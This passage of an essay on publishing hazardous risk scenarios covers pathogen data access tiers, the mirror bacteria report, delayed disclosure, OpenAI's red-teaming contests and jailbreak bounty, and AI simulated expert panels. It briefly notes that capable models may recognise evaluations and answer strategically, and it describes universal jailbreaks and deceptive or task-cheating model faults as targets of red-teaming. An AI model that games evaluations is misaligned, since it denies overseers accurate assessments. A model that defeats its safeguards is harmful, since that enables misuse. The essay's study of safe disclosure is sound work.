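The arrangement works less well as a way of getting criticism. Outsiders who doubt the results must ask IBBIS for permission to check them, and at least one member of the team behind the follow-up paper is affiliated with IBBIS. An applicant who suspects a mistake in the original work would have more reason to trust a gatekeeper that had no part in it. IBBIS could at least publish how many applications it receives and refuses.

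### Setting the levels in advance

The Paraphrase team designed its tiers for one paper. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed a general system in *Science*. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a related paper by many of the same people, set it out in detail. Their Biosecurity Data Levels sort new biological data by how much the data would help an AI model learn something dangerous:

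| Level | Kind of data | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Data on what lets viruses cause pandemics in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses dangerous to people | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
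| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only results that someone had checked could leave. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use patient records this way. A scenario's author could similarly let a sceptic send in a question, such as how much the total falls if one private estimate is halved, and return only the answer.

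Early evidence supports the levels. Two AI models for biology did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of the training. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their ranking rests on the assumption that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences, and if that becomes common, the levels will need revising.

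The proposal applies only to new data, because nobody can recall what is already public. Under the proposal, governments would lift the restrictions when a pathogen is causing a serious outbreak, since fast sharing then saves lives.

Navaie's committees weigh each case, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board that does not fund the research to write clear rules that leave little to local opinion. They point to the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to answer, some of their decisions look arbitrary to scientists, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Under the proposed system, researchers would get an answer by a guaranteed date and could appeal to a neutral body.

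Clear rules work better for pathogen data than for AI risk scenarios. A laboratory can say which virus it studied and how much data it collected, but nobody has a comparable list of features that make a paragraph about AI dangerous. Deadlines for answers and a right of appeal would help in both fields.

### Why the mirror bacteria report came out in full

In December 2024, 38 scientists took the opposite approach, publishing a 299-page technical report alongside their warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. If someone made one, the scientists argued, it might escape many of the natural defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check, infect people, animals and plants, and spread without limit.

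The report acknowledges that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive development, and that this is not always the best way to reduce a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. The first is to prevent accidents and well-meant mistakes. Several laboratories were pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal with funders' support, and would probably have continued without a warning. The second is to build safeguards against misuse while they can still work. Making mirror bacteria within ten years would take an effort on roughly the scale of the Human Genome Project, so a malicious group could hardly do it without unwitting help from respectable scientists. A public warning makes such help less likely and gives an attacker very little to use soon.

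Both reasons depend on who has to change what they are doing. The Paraphrase team could phone its defenders, but nobody could have privately warned everyone who needed to hear about mirror bacteria. Those people were scattered across universities and funding bodies in many countries, and some had not yet started relevant work.

The idea was also already public. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, chemists at Purdue University had pointed out the basic danger after another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992. The report still posed some attention hazard, because a long report in a famous journal attracts far more readers than a remark by chemists.

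#### What critics said

Criticism came at once. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would be at a gross disadvantage compared with ordinary ones and would not survive well. He also doubted that anyone should raise an alarm so far ahead of the technology. In an article by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), a Dr Perrin wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many existing drugs that could help.

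Later work tested part of Ellington's objection. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports on modelling in which natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild, mainly because mirror cells couldn't use much of the food that ordinary microbes eat. According to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, other researchers replied that the study may still underestimate the danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the original warning had already acknowledged that mirror bacteria would start with fewer nutrients, so the dispute is about whether that handicap would be enough to stop them.

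This is better criticism than a vague warning would have produced. The report stated its assumptions about food, immunity and natural enemies, so specialists in each subject could criticize the part they understood without having to explain how to build anything.

The criticism has made one route to disaster look less certain, but it has not changed the recommendation against creating mirror bacteria. Experts debated the risks at a conference in Manchester in September 2025. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad. Glass signed the original warning, so he is not neutral, but Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) quotes no one who wanted to build mirror life. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, asked for more dialogue and warned that some of these molecules could be hazardous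 too.

Official bodies have since moved towards accepting the warning. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* supports the concern. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that the UN's scientific advisory board warned in 2026 that mirror cells could in some scenarios spread past natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results, and that RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life. The same article notes that British government advisers raised a doubt, because the reversed structure that might hide mirror bacteria from the immune system could also make it harder for them to infect ordinary cells.

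The recommendation has survived partly because it puts the burden of proof on its opponents. The scientists said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they are safe, and a model of something that has never existed can hardly provide that evidence. So critics could be right about food without changing the recommendation. Someone who thinks the danger is small may still accept it, because the scientists expect mirror organisms to offer few benefits that ordinary biology could not.

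Several of the 38 authors had wanted to build mirror cells themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* says that some had received a $3 million grant to do so, and that the words "may" and "possible" appear in the report hundreds of times. Authors are easier to trust when they give up their own project and admit how much they don't know, and these authors could show they had done both only by publishing their reasoning.

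### When no fix arrives in time

The Paraphrase team took its approach from software security. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker writes a fix, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details. This works only if defenders can fix the problem before the secret gets out.

Suppose defenders need *f* months to protect themselves, and attackers will learn of the flaw after *s* months even if nobody publishes it. Immediate publication leaves people exposed for *f* months. A private warning leaves them exposed for *f* − *s* months, or not at all if *s* is longer than *f*. Delaying publication therefore reduces the exposure by *f* or *s* months, whichever is shorter. If the payments operators need three months and the flaw stays secret for two, they are exposed for one month instead of three. If a fix takes five years and the flaw stays secret for six months,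 the delay removes only a tenth of the exposure, and critics have nothing to examine in the meantime.

For mirror bacteria, *f* has no known value, because nobody has a countermeasure that would protect all the affected species. Many AI scenarios are similar. A race between governments or the slow loss of human control is not a flaw that an engineer could patch, so waiting for a fix before releasing the material may mean never releasing it.

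#### When word leaks early

Even software doesn't always fit the model, because news of a flaw can leak before the fix is ready. Suppose researchers privately report a critical flaw in software that runs many websites, and a rumour about it spreads two weeks before the fix is due. Attackers then know roughly where to look, and AI models can help them search. The maintainers must rush out whatever fix they have, but they are still better off than if they had first learned of the flaw from the rumour.

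Website owners may also have an emergency measure that does not depend on the fix, such as restricting access to their sites. Anyone planning a delayed release should look for a similar measure before telling a second person. The payments operators might be able to limit certain transactions for a few days. If they know this before a leak, they will lose some business rather than two weeks of service.

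Someone else may also discover a secret without a leak. A widely available model that helps one person find a flaw can help another find the same one, so secrets will probably not last as long as they used to. By the break-even reasoning used earlier for early publication, this means publishing does less harm, since the attackers would soon have known anyway.

#### The backlog

AI may also find flaws faster than people can fix them, and the number of recorded software vulnerabilities has been growing for years. Suppose AI tools have found 5,000 flaws and maintainers have fixed 200 of them.

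Only 4% of the flaws then have a fix. Even at 100 fixes a month, fixing the rest would take four years. A rule that publishes every flaw after, say, 90 days would expose many users whose software has no fix yet.

But attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. That is a reason to sort the backlog by danger, so that maintainers spend their time on the few flaws attackers will use. It is also a reason not to treat every withheld detail as equally urgent. A scenario writer who sends the payments operators 50 speculative weaknesses may delay the repair of the one attackers would use.

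### Choosing between delay, restriction and publication

The cases suggest different rules for different kinds of material:

- Publish in full if the text gives likely attackers little they could use, even with the help of current AI models. Also publish if the people who must act are too many or too scattered to warn privately, and attackers could not use the information for years. Both conditions held for mirror bacteria. A scattered audience alone is not enough, because a text that works today as an attack plan is dangerous however many people need warning.
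- Delay if identifiable defenders can probably protect themselves before the secret gets out. Tell them at once, agree on a date, and count adoption of the fix rather than its release. Prepare a short public warning in case of a leak.
- Restrict if no fix is in sight but critics or defenders still need the details. Match the conditions to the hazard, as NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends for AI tools in biology. Choose a keeper who can stay in place, and give applicants a deadline for an answer and somewhere to appeal.
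- Delete what only an attacker could use.

A delay needs an end date, because defenders who can postpone publication indefinitely have less reason to hurry. But publishing a working attack to punish slow defenders would hurt their customers. If the payments operators miss the three-month date, the author can go next to their regulator instead of the public. If the regulator does nothing either, the author can say publicly that a serious weakness has gone unrepaired for six months, without saying where it is. That puts pressure on the operators but also draws some attention from attackers, so it should come only after the private routes have failed.

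If some networks can never close the gap, perhaps because their equipment is too old, the engineer's explanation should be restricted rather than released later. The public can still learn that some networks remain exposed, roughly what an outage would cost, and what replacing the equipment would cost. People need those facts to debate whether to pay for the replacement.

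## Asking the public for criticism

Once a general description of the payments example is published, anyone can criticise it, including people the author wouldn't have thought to invite. Some will know things that the chosen reviewers didn't, and others may want to show off a cleverer attack. The author can still decide what to ask for, who may answer, who sees the answers and what to publish afterwards. Over the past twenty years, bloggers, companies and a defence ministry have made these choices very differently.

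### Early contests for attack ideas

In April 2006, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked his blog's readers to invent the most unlikely but still plausible terrorist attacks they could. The contest was partly a joke. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, Schneier (2006) called fears based on very specific attacks "movie-plot threats" and thought it silly to build national security policy around them. Readers posted their entries as public comments. In *Movie-Plot Threat Contest Winner*, he counted 892 comments and published the winning plot.

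Some readers accused Schneier of helping terrorists. He replied in *Movie Plot Threat Contest* that good terrorist ideas are "a dime a dozen" and that execution is the hard part, because it requires finding recruits and coordinating plans. That was a reasonable answer in 2006, but it is weaker for the payments example, where AI agents replace most of the people the group would otherwise have to recruit.

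Schneier also got e-mails from readers who thought their ideas were too terrifying to post, and some wouldn't even tell him what they were. His contest therefore missed some of the most careful contributors. An author who wants to hear from these people needs to offer them a private way to reply.

In August 2007, the economist Steven Levitt asked readers of his blog on the *New York Times* website how they would attack if they were terrorists. According to Freakonomics' *Posts Tagged ‘Terrorism’*, he listed ideas of his own and later had to answer fiery criticism. TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror* reports that the post drew just under 600 comments in about a day. Many were earnest suggestions, and others attacked Levitt. He considered the question a public service because he presumed that his readers included far more opponents of terrorism than terrorists.

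That is probably true, but the number of readers is a poor measure of the risk. Defenders would have to sort through 600 ideas and prepare for many of them, while an attacker needs only one that works. It isn't clear that any defender or attacker ever used an idea from either blog.

The French defence ministry also asked for frightening ideas, but kept some of the answers secret. Its Red Team Défense brought together science-fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators to imagine threats to France (Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022). According to the call for bids, reproduced by Theatrum Belli, the team's foresight work is classified and meant to guide military innovation. *Imaginer au-delà de l’imaginaire* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) presents the team as one of several new formats for collective thinking at the ministry.

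The team also published some of its work, including Red Team (2025), a paperback containing two of its scenarios. The public can discuss these scenarios but can't tell whether they are the team's most plausible or only its most harmless.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

In late 2023, OpenAI asked the public how someone might misuse its models. It was setting up a team called Preparedness to deal with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and hoped to discover less obvious dangers and recruit staff. In the entry form, OpenAI (2023) told people to imagine they were a malicious actor with unrestricted access to several of its models, and to consider "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse". The form included an attack on infrastructure as an example.

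In the first part, entrants wrote as the attacker, with limits of 20 words for one answer, 100 for another, and three pages for a linked PDF. In the second part, they imagined that they had joined the Preparedness team and wrote two answers, of up to 300 and 150 words. At 500 words a page, the limits allowed about 1,600 words as the attacker and 450 as a team member. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models, promised to publish novel ideas and entries, and planned to look for recruits among the top contenders.

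This wording rewards the qualities that make an idea dangerous. Attackers probably haven't thought of a unique idea, and if it is also probable and catastrophic, they would gain a lot by reading it. The promise to publish novel entries made this worse, because novelty is a reason to keep an attack idea private.

The grading also favoured dangerous ideas. OpenAI scored entries on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of damage and clarity. It reported that the best entries included proofs of concept and showed what advantages their approach had over one without AI, which is close to the definition of uplift. An entrant would gain nothing under these criteria by showing that a widely feared attack would fail.

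OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It named nine of the ten winners, with entry titles ranging from causing a financial crisis to impeding access to medical care, but does not appear to have published any entry in full. This was safer than publishing entries as promised, but it meant outsiders could not judge the ideas. The linked PDFs were a weak point because they contained the most detailed part of each entry and were hosted on a website that OpenAI may not have controlled.

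OpenAI says the exercise helped it find new types of risk. But although it had asked for something unique, roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence. Persuasion was already on OpenAI's list of concerns. OpenAI could have learned how widely people shared this concern by asking which known risks deserved more attention, without asking anyone to plan an attack.

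Some experimental evidence suggests that wording affects what such exercises find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on AI models. They varied only the attacker's instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises. Several features of the instructions predicted how often the attacks succeeded. They conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that nobody can interpret the results without seeing the instructions. Since the simulated attackers were AI models, the effect on people may be larger or smaller. It still makes sense for an author to publish the exact call for comments alongside the results.

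### A private bounty and an open contest

OpenAI's later competitions asked people to test its models' safety rather than to invent catastrophes. They differed greatly in how much they kept secret:

| | Preparedness Challenge (2023) | GPT-5.5 bio bounty (2026) | gpt-oss contest (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI asked for | New catastrophic misuses | One prompt that defeats the safeguards on five set questions | Up to five new safety problems in one model |
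| Who could enter | Anyone | Vetted applicants | Anyone |
| Who saw the entries | OpenAI | OpenAI | The judges, and the public where entrants shared their work |
| Money on offer | $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten winners | $25,000, later $50,000 | $500,000 in total |
| What OpenAI promised to publish | Novel ideas and entries | Nothing | A report and a set of tests |

#### The bio bounty

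OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. A similar round the year before used ten questions (OpenAI, 2025). Participants in both rounds signed an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications confidential.

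This request is much safer than the Preparedness Challenge because OpenAI chose the questions, so nobody had to think of a new biological threat. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage newcomers from brainstorming such threats, but in 2024 they considered the published red-teaming of AI models for biological risk fairly responsible, partly because it concentrated on known forms of misuse and could lead directly to better security.

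A winning prompt would be dangerous, though, because anyone who obtained it could use it immediately. That justifies both vetting and secrecy, and neither is enough alone. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that judging who is trustworthy is very hard, and mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had passed the agency's checks and spied for Moscow.

The main complaint about the agreement is that it prevents participants from publishing, a consequence VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) also points out. The complaint is fair because the agreement covers much more than the dangerous prompt. A participant who found the safeguards easy to defeat could not even say so publicly.

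In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward, but reported no results. Outsiders can't tell whether it raised the reward because the safeguards had held or because it wanted more applicants. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, whether anyone succeeded and how long any fixes took without revealing any prompts.

#### The gpt-oss contest

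In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two open-weight models and a public contest to find new safety problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), entrants had three weeks to examine the smaller model for faults such as deception or cheating on tasks. Judges scored each finding on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility, and the rules rewarded people for sharing their tools.

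MCML, a German research centre with a team in the top 20, reports in *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) that the challenge drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. The judges chose ten winners, including the company Holistic AI, so fewer than 2% of entries won. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an online symposium where fifteen teams presented their work.

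Openness made more sense here than in the bio bounty. Anyone could download the model and study it in private, so attackers could look for faults without being invited to. OpenAI also couldn't repair copies that people had downloaded, and businesses using the model needed to know about its faults to protect themselves.

A fault in an open model may also exist in closed ones. ndurner reports that one team's finding also applied to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Organisers of open contests should check whether a finding affects other systems and warn the makers of those systems before anyone publishes it.

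Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the contest but objected that it favoured novel problems over known harms. She also asked whether the findings would lead to changes or only to paperwork. The objection isn't decisive, since a company can look for new faults while repairing old ones. Her concern about the findings has become stronger, because OpenAI promised a report and an open set of tests based on the confirmed findings, and more than a year later neither seems to have appeared.

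### Asking the public to rank risks

OpenAI also took part in an exercise that asked the public to rank their concerns about AI rather than to find attacks or faults. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise, which ran for two weeks in June 2023 with 1,000 Americans, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants repeatedly chose between two endings to a sentence about what they wanted to be sure of if AI was to be safe, and they could add endings of their own. The organisers scored each statement by how often it won, and six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI.

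The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. The five with the highest scores all came from participants. If it made no difference who wrote a statement, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. Statements added late probably got fewer votes, which makes their scores less reliable, but the result is still a good reason to let people add to a list instead of only ranking it.

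The top statement was about people relying too much on AI they do not understand. The organisers also grouped the statements by subject. Oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk. Misuse was the highest-ranked specific risk, and worry about excessive regulation came last. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to respond to the report. It accepted that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but otherwise mostly pointed to work it was already doing.

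This kind of feedback can correct an author's sense of what matters to people without helping an attacker. Someone who writes only about attackers would learn that many readers worry more about ordinary dependence on AI. In the payments example, residents could point out that missed wages would hurt them more than closed shops.

A ranking can't correct a probability or reveal a faulty step in a scenario, because people can prefer one statement to another without knowing how likely either danger is. It also favours statements that nobody could dislike. For example, the wish that AI be "used to help (not hurt) people" came fourth, but it gives a company nothing to act on.

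Under their own rules, the organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The exercise therefore shows that participants wanted regulation, but not how many would have preferred to stop AI development.

### Bets and rewards after *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wanted criticism of its complete scenario, *AI 2027*, so it invited sceptics to bet against the scenario and offered money to people who found errors. In a post a few weeks after publication, it reported that it had confirmed two bets out of many offers. Diego Basch bet $100 on the timing of the "superhuman coder". Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than an older forecast by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and receives $100 if he wins, so he needs about an 89% chance of winning to break even.

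Kulveit's terms show how confident he is, which a written objection often doesn't. They also revealed a disagreement within the team. The post's author joked that the team was practically giving Kulveit money, although it needed only an 11% chance of winning to break even. But a bet doesn't explain the reasoning behind it, and these bets won't be settled until 2028. The team also found that most offers depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, so it asked instead for conditional bets about what would happen if it did.

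Bets are less suitable for misuse scenarios. A large bet that an attack will happen gives the bettor a financial interest in the attack. People also learn very little from a bet on a rare event. If one person puts the chance of a long payments outage at 0.1% and another at 1%, five years without an outage would be almost equally likely under both estimates. It would be better to bet on the harmless parts of the scenario, such as whether agents can complete a software project that would otherwise take thirty specialists.

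The reward for errors led to at least one important result, a $500 payment to titotal for a critique of the timing model. But a Reddit user named Peter Johnson had publicly spotted part of the problem earlier, within weeks of publication. Johnson objected that the model's accelerating trend would produce very advanced AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team defended the trend but admitted that they had built it in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should explain the trend's influence more clearly. The private reviewers had not raised this, so the episode is good evidence that an open call can find errors that closed review misses.

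Other public criticism was useful because it was specific. Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of a leading AI data centre. The team replied that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be a few months at most. At that rate, growth makes up for a 17% cost increase in about six weeks. Another reader wrote an alternative scenario, which prompted the team's concession about shocks such as a market crash.

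A large response may still contain little criticism. One video about the scenario attracted 575 comments, and the team read some of them but decided not to reply. Narrower questions will get fewer answers, but the author should be able to read them all.

### A call for comments on the payments example

A call for comments should make it easier to send a reason for doubt than a better attack. For the payments example, it might read:

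> I have published a scenario in which a small group uses AI agents to interrupt a regional payments network for two weeks. I put the chance of this within five years at 0.1%, based on a 20% chance that a group tries, a 10% chance that an attempt causes an outage, and a 5% chance that the outage lasts two weeks. Please tell me where I am wrong: (1) Why would this scenario fail, considering motive, money, timing and recovery rather than technical details? (2) What evidence would change one of my probabilities, and to what? (3) Which defences would prevent long outages or reduce the harm, whatever the cause? (4) What harm, or which people, have I left out? Please do not suggest a better attack, supply the missing method or identify a weak point in any network. If your point depends on how an attack would work, please do not write it here or in an e-mail. Instead, please tick "private point"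 and give only your field and contact details, and I will arrange a secure conversation. If you have found a weakness in a real network, please tell its operator directly. I will read every comment before it appears. Comments close in six weeks, and a month later I will publish a summary and explain any change to my estimates. I will pay $200 for each of the five most useful answers to questions 3 and 4, and for each of the five best-supported changes to the first or last probability.

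The first question discourages technical reasons, which could help an attacker repair the plan. Answers to the second should include a number as well as evidence, so the author can see how much an objection matters. If a criminologist names a review of past cases that would lower the 20%, the author can look for it.

The prize excludes the estimated 10% chance that an attempt causes an outage. If the author paid for changes to that figure, the surest way to win would be to describe a more effective attack. People can still dispute the estimate publicly by comparing it with past attacks, or ask to discuss it privately.

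The private route follows Bakerlee and Alexanian's practice. They invite questions through an online form, ask people not to include sensitive details, and offer to arrange a more secure conversation, such as a phone call. An ordinary "confidential comments" box would be worse because it would collect the most dangerous replies in one place.

The author should try the call on two or three friendly readers first. If one of them replies with an attack, the author should rewrite the questions before thousands of people see them.

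### Moderating the replies

Some people will ignore the instructions or drift away from them without noticing. Bakerlee and Alexanian give advice on stepping in kindly when a discussion moves towards hazardous detail. They wrote it for biosecurity courses, but most of it also works in a public meeting or forum about the payments example:

- Interrupt. Agree at the start that anyone may stop the discussion to check whether it is becoming hazardous. If people begin to compare the weaknesses of different networks, the chair can say, "We don't need that detail to judge the scenario."
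- Reframe. Replace the hazardous question with a historical case, a black-box example or the question on which a decision depends. The chair could say, "Suppose the group does cause an outage. What decides how long it lasts?"
- Redirect. Change the subject without explaining why. If someone has just mentioned a real weakness, the chair can ask how much cash local shops keep.
- Act later, or do nothing. The chair can speak to the person privately after the meeting, or let a minor remark pass.

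Interrupting works best early, while the discussion is still vague. If the chair reacts with alarm after someone has said something specific and correct, everyone in the room will realize that it mattered. Bakerlee and Alexanian call this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Redirecting the discussion avoids the effect, but the speaker may return to the point unless someone talks to them privately later.

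Redirecting is less effective in writing because the comment stays on the page. Deleting the comment may be worse than leaving it if the site then shows "removed by a moderator" in the middle of a discussion about backup systems. That notice would show anyone who had copied the comment that it was worth keeping, and show other readers which topic to investigate.

The simplest remedy is to review comments before publishing them, so that a withheld comment leaves no visible gap. Reviewing the 892 comments on Schneier's contest at two minutes each would have taken about 30 hours. An author without that much time can open comments for a few hours a day, or accept them only through a form and publish a summary.

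If a hazardous comment appears, the author could close the discussion and replace it with a summary. This removes many harmless comments too, but makes it harder to tell which one was dangerous. It works best if the author has routinely replaced earlier discussions with summaries. The author should also contact the commenter, who may have meant well and could otherwise post the comment again elsewhere. If the comment describes a real weakness, the operators need to hear about it the same day.

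Moderators can also misuse these powers to hide embarrassing criticism, so the author can publish the rules beforehand and ask someone independent to check a random sample of the withheld comments. The final summary can give one total for everything withheld, including spam, abuse and duplicates, because attackers would learn from a separate count of dangerous comments that there was something to find. Anyone whose comment is withheld should get a private explanation and a chance to rewrite it. For example, the security engineer could replace an account of the failing step with "I think 10% is too high, and I have told the author why in private."

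## AI models as reviewers and as readers

Before anyone else sees the payments example, its author can ask an AI model to criticise it. The model can check the arithmetic, list assumptions the author didn't notice making, and argue the manager's or the criminologist's side. It can also compare a forecast's code with its written description, which almost none of *AI 2027*'s private reviewers did. A current coding model would probably have found that the code never used the benchmark curve.

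The wording of a request to a model matters as much as the wording of a public call for comments. If the author asks how the attack plan could work better, the answer may contain the missing method, which is then stored in a chat log. It is safer to ask which probability has the weakest support, without discussing how the attack works. The author can also ask which sentences in the public version reveal most about the method, without asking the model to name the method.

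### What the provider keeps

An AI review has a smaller audience than any closed review, but the draft still goes to a company. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the rules for personal accounts. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. If the user allows training on chats, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years with identifying details removed, and deleting a chat later doesn't take it out of models already trained. This permission has been on by default since September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic does not use "incognito" chats to improve its models.

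Anthropic may keep a chat for up to two years if an automated system flags it as a breach of the usage policy, and the company lists flagged chats among its sources of training data. Even a harmless draft about an attack could well trigger a flag, so the company may keep the most sensitive drafts longest.

The strongest models also offer less privacy. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, the company keeps everything users send to and receive from its most capable models for 30 days on all platforms. It may review this material for safety, so a person could read the draft. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to retain nothing, but only with its other models.

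None of this matters much for a general description, and storing one on a company's server for 30 days is probably less risky than e-mailing it to a careless reviewer. The private notes are more sensitive, but an author who wants an AI review of them can run an open-weight model on a computer they control, so no provider receives the text. The engineer's working substitute shouldn't go into any chatbot, because only the operators need it.

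### Refusals and wider access

Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate questions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Through the programme, OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with it, after checking their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

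OpenAI offers biologists other ways to get access to its models. Organisations can apply for wider use of its mainstream models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* by describing themselves and their plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the specialised model GPT-Rosalind has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for vetted developers and government partners who build defences.

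These programmes admit organisations, so someone writing a scenario alone would struggle to get in. They also would not help with a scenario about payments. An author who gets a refusal can usually ask about motive, timing or recovery instead. A refusal is poor evidence that a draft is dangerous, because safeguards can react to the subject rather than to how much the draft would help an attacker, and getting an answer does not show that the draft is safe.

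### Panels of simulated experts

Authors can ask AI models for probabilities as well as comments. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts wanted to know whether simulated experts could replace or assist human ones, because few people understand both AI and the field it might disrupt. Human panels are also slow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

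In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the Delphi method with AI models in every role, including the coordinator's. They gave a model the relevant evidence and prompted it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated specialist gave an estimate, a plausible range and reasons, then revised the estimate after reading the coordinator's summary.

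Nobody can observe the true chance of most catastrophes, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. For three published tests of hacking ability, they hid one AI agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two open-weight models did about as well as the frontier ones, which is encouraging for authors who want to keep their notes off a company's servers.

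This task is easier than estimating the chance of a payments outage, because the panels had scores from similar agents to work from. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, the panels lost most of their accuracy. On one of the tests, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and risk scenarios often depend on that kind of system. These tests used only one round of answers, so they don't show whether the discussion between simulated experts helps.

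#### How closely they match people

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-simulated experts with human experts on a model of ransomware attacks. The AI probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But they resembled those of the more cautious human experts, so small errors in the same direction may add up and make the estimate of total risk too low. Unlike the human estimates, the AI estimates also did not rise steadily with the AI's assumed ability.

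Lorenz and Fritz reproduced this study and two others. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in making malicious software with help from AI models of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's by nearly 13. The two panels' estimates differed from each other by almost 17 points, so a model's agreement with one panel is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

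The simulated experts did worse on distant forecasts and on quantities without an obvious starting point, such as the number of attackers. Both AI panels gave a middle estimate of about 65 millimetres for how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050 under strong warming, while human experts gave 120. The estimates differed this much even though the human study came out in 2019, so the models may have seen it in training.

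Five simulated specialists also vary much less than five people. Different specialists played by the same model disagreed by 2.4 points in the first round of the ransomware study and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same specialist played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. An author should therefore use models from at least two companies and keep the first-round answers, because final agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the estimate is.

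#### Asking AI to judge AI

A deeper problem, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that the estimators are the same kind of system as the one they assess. The estimators' answers reflect their training data, and more capable models may recognise an evaluation and answer strategically. If models were trained on *AI 2027* and thousands of comments on it, their agreement with it is hardly independent. Policymakers may also distrust even an accurate AI estimate.

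The problem is worse for some parts of a scenario than others. In the payments example, a model asked whether agents can replace thirty specialists is judging systems like itself. A trial on an ordinary software project would be better evidence than the model's answer. A model asked how long operators take to recover from outages doesn't have this conflict of interest, though it may lack the facts.

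For now, simulated panels are most useful for finding badly worded questions before human experts see them. In the ransomware study, both AI panels gave ransom figures that looked much too low. Lorenz and Fritz read the stated reasons and found that most of the simulated specialists had multiplied the usual payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays. The question had not made clear that it covered only victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's figures came within 6% of the human ones. An author can repeat this kind of check in an afternoon, but human experts might not agree to a second round.

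### Whether a scenario gives an AI system ideas

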